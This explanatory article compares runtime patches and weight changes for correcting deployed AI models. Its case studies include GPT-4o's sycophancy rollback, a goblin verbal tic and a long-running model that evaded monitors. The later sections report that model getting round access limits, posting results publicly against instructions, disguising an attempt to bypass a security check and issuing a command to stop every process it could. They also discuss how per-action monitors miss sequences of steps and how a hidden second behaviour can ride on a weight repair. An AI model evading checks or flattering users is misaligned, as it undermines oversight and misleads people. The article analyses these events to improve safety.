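# Runtime patches and weight changes as ways to correct deployed AI models

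## Where a correction can be made, and what makes it accountable

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Most people use models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which add written instructions, filters and monitoring software. The answer a user reads depends on all of these as well as the model. So when a deployed model misbehaves, for example by flattering users or refusing harmless medical questions, its developer can intervene in several places. A runtime patch is a correction that acts while the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged, whereas a weight change alters them.

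The terms "runtime patch" and "weight change" don't reliably indicate how much effort a correction takes or how deep it goes. Some runtime patches take weeks of work, and some weight changes involve only three numbers.

### The path of one request

When a user asks a chat app what a high potassium value on a blood test means, the app's software first places a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, in front of the question. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps do this at the start of every conversation, according to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The developer can make a correction here by adding or deleting a sentence, and later conversations start from the new text. This costs almost nothing, but Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rate prompting as only middling on reliability, because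 small changes in phrasing or in the order of examples can shift the result. The edit may also apply only within the app. Anthropic's prompt updates, for example, do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

The question then reaches an input classifier, a separate model that flags requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that anyone can download. It reads the user's request before the main model generates anything, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with the category of rule involved. The developer can have a flag trigger either a refusal or a fallback, which sends the request to another, usually less capable, model.

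When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the classifier that triggers the model's biology fallbacks caught nearly every biology question. Correcting this meant changing which questions the classifier caught. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, and questions about lab results were among those that triggered fewer. The retraining changed the classifier's weights but not Fable 5's, so for Fable 5 it was a runtime patch.

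Past the classifier, the text enters the model's layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, the activations, into another. A developer can add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its behaviour in one direction. Software can also read the activations without touching them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, do so with a linear probe, which computes

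p = σ(w · ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe is cheap because the model has already computed ψ in the course of answering.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic's earlier design had one classifier for requests and another that checked only answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Their final system runs a probe over all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of probe and classifier that needs more compute. In a trial on production traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the earlier design. A developer who finds a fault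 at this stage can change a threshold, retrain one classifier or add another.

A developer can also intervene while an agent, a model that acts through software tools, is working. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then get a request to review the action; through the API, the task stops. OpenAI also trains refusals into the model's weights. On OpenAI's tests with prompts written to defeat its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the refusal training, since the two models differ in many other ways.

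### Changes to the stored weights

The smallest weight change is a weight edit, a calculated adjustment to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports edits, written by a language model, that removed all 16 detected flaws in a set of small networks. The median edit changed three parameters. Fine-tuning is less targeted, because the developer trains the finished model further on new examples or rewards, and any of its weights may change. Unlearning is meant to remove something, such as a person's data or a dangerous skill, usually by further training against it. A developer can also restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from an earlier date, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. This removes the fault along with everything else the model had gained since the copy was saved.

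A compact notation for all this comes from Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*. It writes the system as

f(x; θ, φ)

where x is the input, θ the core weights and φ the parts that the developer can remove. Konduru's φ consists of detachable parameters, but the symbol stretches easily to cover system prompts, classifiers and steering vectors. A runtime patch takes (θ, φ) to (θ, φ′). A weight change takes it to (θ′, φ). Removing the patches altogether, which Konduru calls unloading, gives (θ, ∅).

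Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both sold by Anthropic, are a clear example of one θ with two φ. Their *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Konduru also measured what comes back after a removal, on two open-weight models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to every possible output. From it Konduru builds a recoverability factor:

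RF = 1 − D(original, recovered) / D(original, adapted)

RF is 1 for full recovery and 0 for no recovery. Unloading the patch φ brought the divergence below 0.000001, so RF was 1. After direct changes to the weights θ, RF was 0, and the remaining divergence grew with the size of the change, from 0.169 to 14.7 on the smaller model.

That zero reflects the experiment's design, which withheld the original weights and so left nothing to restore from. A developer who has kept a checkpoint can restore θ exactly. Konduru's result therefore supports only a practical point, that a removable patch can be undone by removing it, while undoing a weight change depends on having saved the original weights.

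### One adapter, stored in two ways

The line between θ and φ is partly a matter of filing, and adapters show this best. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to adjust a model. The common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, dates from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A model's layers consist largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

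W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the developer chooses a small rank r. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing, and training adjusts only A and B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 weights in the original matrix. However, BA can represent only a limited set of changes to that matrix. Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were enough on the tasks they tried, but they did not expect this to hold for every task.

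After training, the developer can keep the adapter detached. For an input h, the layer then computes Wh and BAh separately and adds the results. W stays unchanged on disk, so deleting the adapter's two small files removes the correction. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from a shared base model. The developer can instead merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and saving the sum as W′, then run the model as usual. The usual reason for merging, given in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), is that a merged model runs with no extra computation or delay.

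Both forms compute the same function, apart from rounding, so a user who sees only the answers could not tell them apart. But by the definitions above, the detached adapter is a runtime patch and the merged one is a weight change. Subtracting BA from W′ reverses the merge if someone kept B and A, and a saved copy of W can also be restored. If nobody kept B and A or a copy of W, nothing in the 16.8 million numbers of W′ shows where the correction is.

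A correction made by changing a model's weights can still leave a record of what changed if the changes are stored separately. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which a model updates its own weights but leaves the file its developer shipped unchanged, saving each update as an increment against that file. Increments compressed to two bits per weight kept 99.4% of the recall achieved with 16-bit increments, at an eighth of the size.

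### Five tests

Knowing whether a correction is a runtime patch or a weight change settles little, so it makes more sense to ask what people can do with each correction afterwards.

1. Can the developer undo it? Deleting a detached adapter brings back the earlier model, while fine-tuning without a saved checkpoint leaves no sure way back.
2. Can an outsider inspect it? Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, and leaves the other versions unpublished.
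3. Does a record tie it to a version? Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a model under the dated name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and schedule its retirement for 30 November 2026.
4. Who can remove it? Only Anthropic can lift the classifiers around Fable 5, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter its maker recommends.
5. Does it reach the cause or only the symptom? Fable 5's biology classifier diverts a virology question to another model and leaves Fable 5's knowledge of virology where it was.

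A correction can pass some of these tests and fail others. Prompt edits are easy to inspect and undo, and in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) therefore argues that self-modifying AI systems in credit screening should change only their instructions and tool logic, never their weights. A reviewer can read such an edit line by line, attach a cause and a test result to it, and reverse it by restoring the old text, none of which a weight update naturally allows.

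Akhtyamov's own simulation shows how a readable, reversible change can still be a bad one. A screening rule changed, false alarms rose, and software proposed edits to reduce them. One version accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Over 90 runs it accepted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 runs the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. False alarms had fallen because the system was flagging fewer cases. A stricter version tested each edit on past cases relabelled under the new rule. It accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of them harmful on held-out cases. The agent was a simple program with no language model, so the results are evidence about the value of the check but provide little evidence about how real prompts behave.

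Hosted systems are weakest on the version test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine used dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which dated model each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. For instance, the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. This gap seems technically avoidable, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a fingerprint computed from its contents, which an evaluator can check later.

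Even when θ is fixed and has a dated name, much of φ goes unrecorded. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8; by August 2026 they went to Opus 5. A user whose request was flagged could therefore get a different answer without any change to Fable 5's weights. To explain the difference, a version record has to list prompts, classifiers, adapters and settings as well as weights. Steering makes this problem worse. Ostermann and colleagues count it among the easily reversible methods, but warn that it complicates attribution and accountability because a developer can apply it dynamically.

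Weight edits tend to have the opposite weakness. The clinical repairs acted as close to the cause as a correction can, cutting the error in the faulty region to zero. Anyone can read a list of three altered numbers, but they may still not know what the edit does. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes adding a second, unrequested behaviour to the weights changed by a small, published repair, while keeping the repair's large benefit to the model's mathematics. The test covered only one model, one repair and a harmless marker, so it doesn't establish how common such additions are. It does show that an edit's small size and measured benefit are no substitute for inspecting what else it does.

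Whether a correction should be easy to remove depends on the case. A developer who has just shipped a faulty filter wants to withdraw it within minutes. But if the filter guards against serious misuse, anyone else running the model could remove it just as easily. A correction merged into the weights may be the better choice there because it is harder to remove.

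## GPT-4o in April 2025: a prompt fix, then a return to the old weights

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o introduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI first applied a runtime patch by rewriting the system prompt, then about a day later made a weight change by going back to an older copy of the weights. Because both corrections addressed the same fault, they can be compared directly.

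### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see clearly that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paid users later that day.

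Some of the flattery was silly. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. In a more worrying case, described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

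### How the reward came to favour flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts affects what the model learns.

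For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If user approval makes up 40% of the total, the scores become

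honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

and training now favours flattery. The primary signal still prefers honesty as much as before, but it counts for less.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for the real signals, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Its staff had also seen memory of earlier chats make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

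### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with other users'. Users who got the update liked it, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval would naturally do well on a test that measured approval, so the A/B tests were poor evidence that the new training signal was safe,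 however many users took part.

OpenAI says some of its human testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, however, say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault by name before the launch. OpenAI released the update anyway because its metrics were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

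### What the two prompts show

OpenAI did not publish the old or the new system prompt. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal them, and the developer Simon Willison compared the two in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone over the course of a conversation and "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI asked for warmth combined with honesty and added, "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

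OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison had at first thought the line was the cause, and he added a correction. Comparing the prompts would have led anyone to suspect it, and a post by OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin seemed to support that suspicion. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects but had "found an antidote". The new prompt was a temporary workaround while OpenAI rolled back the model.

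So a prompt edit can be easy to read and still mislead people about the cause of a problem. The leaked texts were good evidence of what OpenAI had changed on Sunday night, but they revealed little about what had gone wrong on Friday, because the fault was in the weights.

OpenAI published no measurement of how well the prompt fix worked. The company said only that the fix was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect on a model's answers than changes in post-training.

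A later experiment suggests that a prompt can reduce sycophancy but can also make a model withhold reassurance from people who ought to get it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models on 390 scenarios designed to draw out sycophancy. With a baseline system prompt, the models failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of them. With a prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy, every model's failure rate dropped clearly. In another 110 scenarios, where the user deserved some validation, the accuracy prompt made the models do worse, and about half of the new failures were severe. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a developer who tests a prompt fix only on opening answers would miss most of them. GPT-4o was an older model and may have responded to its new prompt differently.

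Another concern was that an instruction might just hide the fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". He thought the problem came from how developers train models to be helpful, and research on open models has since supported him on that point. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined five model families and found that models already treated a user's claim as evidence before post-training. But the habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects came from post-training, which a system prompt does not undo, and it was unrelated to how firmly the model held the answer.

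### What each correction left on record

OpenAI released the prompt fix on the day it concluded that something was wrong, and the fix reduced the flattery. The rollback, which removed the whole update, took until Tuesday. Because the fault affected hundreds of millions of people, using a fast partial correction while the complete one was under way seems sensible.

The rollback did not fully restore the earlier system. According to the GPT-5 System Card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt for the version of GPT-4o that stayed in service. Users ended up with the old weights (θ) and a new prompt (φ), a combination that had not been in service before the update.

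OpenAI's release notes do not mention Sunday's prompt change. In the entry for 25 April, OpenAI said it had improved memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics, and had made "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. In the entry for 29 April, it said it had reverted the update because of overly agreeable responses, and linked to its explanations. The company did sometimes log prompt edits. On 12 May, for example, it recorded a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant to make the model call the image generator when users wanted a picture.

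OpenAI conceded that its release notes had not contained enough information. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It promised to explain the known limitations of such updates in future.

OpenAI also did not publicly identify the restored weights, referring only to "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT-4o version". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the faulty update HH and its replacement GG, which dated from late March. In March 2025, OpenAI had said it planned to offer that month's improvements through its API as a dated model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it had not done so by August 2026, and that the latest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024. OpenAI withdrew the undated version from the API in February 2026, so outside researchers have no dated copy of the restored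 model to test for sycophancy.

### Can a weight change be reversed?

OpenAI reversed a weight change in about a day. This appears to contradict Konduru, who argues that such changes suffer from "structural irreversibility", meaning that no general procedure can restore the model's original behaviour without a saved checkpoint or retraining. The same weights serve many behaviours, so training in a new one disturbs others, and the effects become too entangled to separate afterwards.

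Konduru states the argument about weights as a lemma. If training turns the weights θ into θ′ and nobody keeps θ, any attempt to recover the original model has to search an enormous number of possible settings, with no guarantee of finding one that behaves the same. He concludes that, outside special cases, the recovered model will differ from the original by at least some ε > 0. He gives only a sketch of a proof, which shows that the search is difficult and may fail, but not that it must always leave a difference.

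His recoverability factor, RF, falls between 0 and 1 when a repair is partial. Suppose that an update moves a model to a divergence of 0.40 from its original behaviour, and that the developer, having no checkpoint, retrains it until the divergence is 0.10. Then

RF = 1 − 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.75

and a quarter of the divergence remains. If the developer restores a checkpoint instead, the divergence falls to 0 and RF is 1. A clumsy repair could also make things worse. If it raised the divergence to 0.60, RF would be −0.5, even though Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1.

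Konduru compared the output probabilities of two Qwen2.5 models before and after changes to their weights, using a fixed set of prompts and averaging over three random seeds. On the larger model, three increasingly strong changes produced divergences of 0.355, 8.78 and 15.6. He also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693. With the strongest change, it reached 0.691, so the altered model's output had almost nothing in common with the original's. These changes were much more destructive than any a company would knowingly ship in a product update.

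Konduru reports an RF of 0 for weight changes because he restored nothing. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison, he gives recoverability after weight changes as 30% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 40% for the 3-billion model and 10% for a 7-billion model. He does not reconcile these figures with the zeros, and his description of the set-up does not mention the 7-billion model.

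The result for adapters is more solid, but it holds only for complete removal. Partial removal was unpredictable. When Konduru increased the rate of removal in steps, the remaining divergence ranged from 0.002 to 18.6 until the rate reached 0.6. A developer who wants to withdraw an adapter should therefore remove all of it.

The lemma assumes that nobody kept a copy of the original weights, but OpenAI had kept one. Storing a copy costs an AI company little, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. OpenAI spent the day mainly on switching a huge service over without destabilising it. The lemma therefore matters less to developers than to people who receive only the altered model, such as a customer whose supplier has deleted the original.

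Even someone without the original weights can sometimes reverse a small edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, using only the edited model. Each edit had changed a single fact, such as who holds a political office. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices ordered by size. Such an edit has to be prominent to override what the model learned earlier, so it tends to show up in the largest of these matrices. They deleted up to fifteen of the largest and checked whether the model then predicted the same next word as the original.

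At best, the method recovered the original output for 94% of edits on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. Removing the false fact was easier than restoring the true one. On GPT-J, only about 2% of the edits remained at the best setting, but a fifth of the original answers had not returned. On Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the edits remained.

Deleting whole components also removes edits that someone wanted to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits by shrinking individual entries within the large components. In one test on GPT2-XL, the model gave the edited answer for only 21% of the facts meant to stay edited after deleting whole components, compared with 74% after using the selective method. The selective method relies on different edits occupying different entries,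 which the experiments support only when the number of edits is moderate.

These results count against a strict reading of Konduru's claim, but they would have helped little with GPT-4o. Both teams reversed edits to individual facts, made by methods that leave compact changes to weights in known locations. OpenAI's update came from new post-training that combined many adjustments and could have altered weights throughout the model. Restoring a saved checkpoint is still the only reliable way to undo a change like that.

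### What the rollback could not undo

Rolling back the update removed the gains in memory and problem-solving that OpenAI had announced on 25 April. The company went back only as far as GG, the March version, even though Altman, its chief executive, had just written that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, made GPT-4o too sycophantic. GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

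Konduru's factor would not detect this. OpenAI's rollback of the weights scores a perfect 1 when measured against GG, because the factor measures only whether a model has returned to a chosen reference point, not whether that reference point was good. A developer would need to measure sycophancy directly for an incident like this one, and OpenAI's release process had no such test at the time.

The rollback also could not undo conversations that had already taken place. HH was live for less than a week, but some people may have acted on its advice. Over a longer period, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article describes harm throughout the spring and summer of 2025, most of which came after the rollback, so the April update cannot explain all of it. If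 anything, the timing suggests that removing HH left much of the problem in place.

OpenAI also had to correct the training process that had produced HH. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. These are OpenAI's own measurements and compare two different models, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes. Unlike the prompt fix and the rollback, this correction addressed the reward that had gone wrong.

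OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some users objected. Wu analysed 61,846 public posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that people valued the way of working and the relationship they had built with it over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 Altman announced a new version of ChatGPT that could, if users wanted, have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

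## Two OpenAI fixes that combined runtime controls with retraining

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update by going back to older weights because a single release had made the fault much worse. A rollback would have helped less with two faults the company described in 2026. One was a verbal habit that had grown over several releases of its GPT-5 models. The other was a new model's tendency to get around restrictions while working alone for long periods. In both cases, OpenAI changed its training and added a runtime control.

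### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

The habit was mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave only these relative increases, so both words may still have been rare, and the company was not especially alarmed.

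GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise and a second investigation. ChatGPT at that time let users pick a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain part of this without any fault in training. To look for a training cause, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without either word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the advantage, but even a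 small advantage can matter because it applies again in every round of training.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the reward had probably changed the model's behaviour under other prompts too.

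OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contained the tic, developers reused some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and models trained on those examples produced the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

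This account is fairly convincing, but all of the evidence is observational. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI published no such comparison and said only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

### A prompt for a model already in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Retiring the personality had removed the prompt that most reliably triggered the habit, but the habit remained in the weights.

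Employees immediately noticed the goblins when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt. The instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", bans mention of these and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction appears twice in the same document.

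Outsiders found the rule before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI had published Codex's instructions with the code for its command-line version, so anyone could read them, whereas someone had to coax GPT-4o's system prompt out of ChatGPT. Willison (2026) quoted the rule on 28 April, a day before OpenAI's post. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment that night, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, partly confirmed on X that the model's overuse of "goblin" was behind the rule. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that public interest prompted OpenAI's explanation.

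The instruction covered only Codex. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted logs in which an agent running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a different program, used "goblin" several times in one day.

OpenAI's post included a command for switching the correction off, which is useful only because the model still has the habit. The command copies Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 into a temporary file, leaves out every line containing "goblins", and starts Codex with the remaining instructions.

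That is harmless with goblins but would not be with a dangerous habit. A prompt like this can also mislead the developer about whether retraining worked, because it would make mentions of goblins rarer in Codex even if the next model's training had not improved. Checking the retraining requires counting those mentions with the instruction removed. OpenAI published no such count for GPT-5.5, with or without the instruction.

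No published count shows whether later models have lost the habit, either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI had described its goals for better writing and shown selected examples, but had not given an overall rate of tics.

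Goblins are probably no longer a prominent problem in GPT-6 Astra, though the evidence is weak. The best available evidence is *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, which deals with behaviour that OpenAI had observed in Astra. It warns that the model "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt to discourage them. The prompt names "delve", "leverage" and "Bottom Line:", among others, but no creatures. The suggested remedy for these other tics is again a list of things to avoid, which customers now have to add themselves. Wu and colleagues point out that such lists can change a model's wording without changing its judgement.

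### The long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

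Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it got around limits on outside access and posted results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. In another, a security check blocked its attempt to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and it disguised its next attempt to evade the check. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour. Many of the usual safety controls also check one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of actions that each looked acceptable.

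OpenAI paused access to the model and worked on both its weights and the controls around it. It first turned the observed failures into new tests designed to resemble real use in content and length. It then trained the model to remember its instructions, because it had found that its models became worse at this over long runs. OpenAI found that the extra training kept the model within bounds for longer.

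The main runtime control was a monitor that reads everything the model has done so far in a run (its trajectory) and looks for signs that it is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions. After testing the new safeguards on past failures, it restored limited access, and it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

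Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the report, but argued that the central problem remained. He thought the model had misbehaved because its drive to finish a task overrode its instructions, and doubted that it had forgotten them. In his view, the new system mostly caught attempts to misbehave without removing the motivation behind them.

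The report partly supports him. In the disguised attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was taking these steps to get past the check. It plainly had not forgotten the check, so better memory alone would be an odd fix. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for the public posting, where the benchmark's instructions told participants to post publicly and conflicted with the user's request. OpenAI presented memory as one example of its alignment work, so it may also have trained against deliberate circumvention without describing how.

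### Testing a fix on past failures

In a replay, a developer reconstructs the situation in which a model misbehaved and runs it again with the correction in place. OpenAI replayed a "small set" of environments and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It did not say how many environments it used, how many attempts the model made, what share the monitor caught, or how often it raised false alarms. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the monitor's catch rate rose from 10% to 50% or from 50% to 99%.

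The severity judgement is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. That was luck, and the same command could take effect next time.

Replaying only the runs that went wrong can also make an ineffective fix look quite successful. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of its runs in some environment, and a developer chooses the environment because of one such run. If the developer replays it with the same model and no new safeguards, the model will still behave well 70% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that a replay might not reproduce the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. To correct for this, a developer also has to replay the old system many times and use its results as the baseline.

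OpenAI came closer to this in September, when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past internal Codex tasks. For each task, researchers kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated the results for severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). The comparison used ordinary tasks rather than a handful of runs chosen because they had gone wrong.

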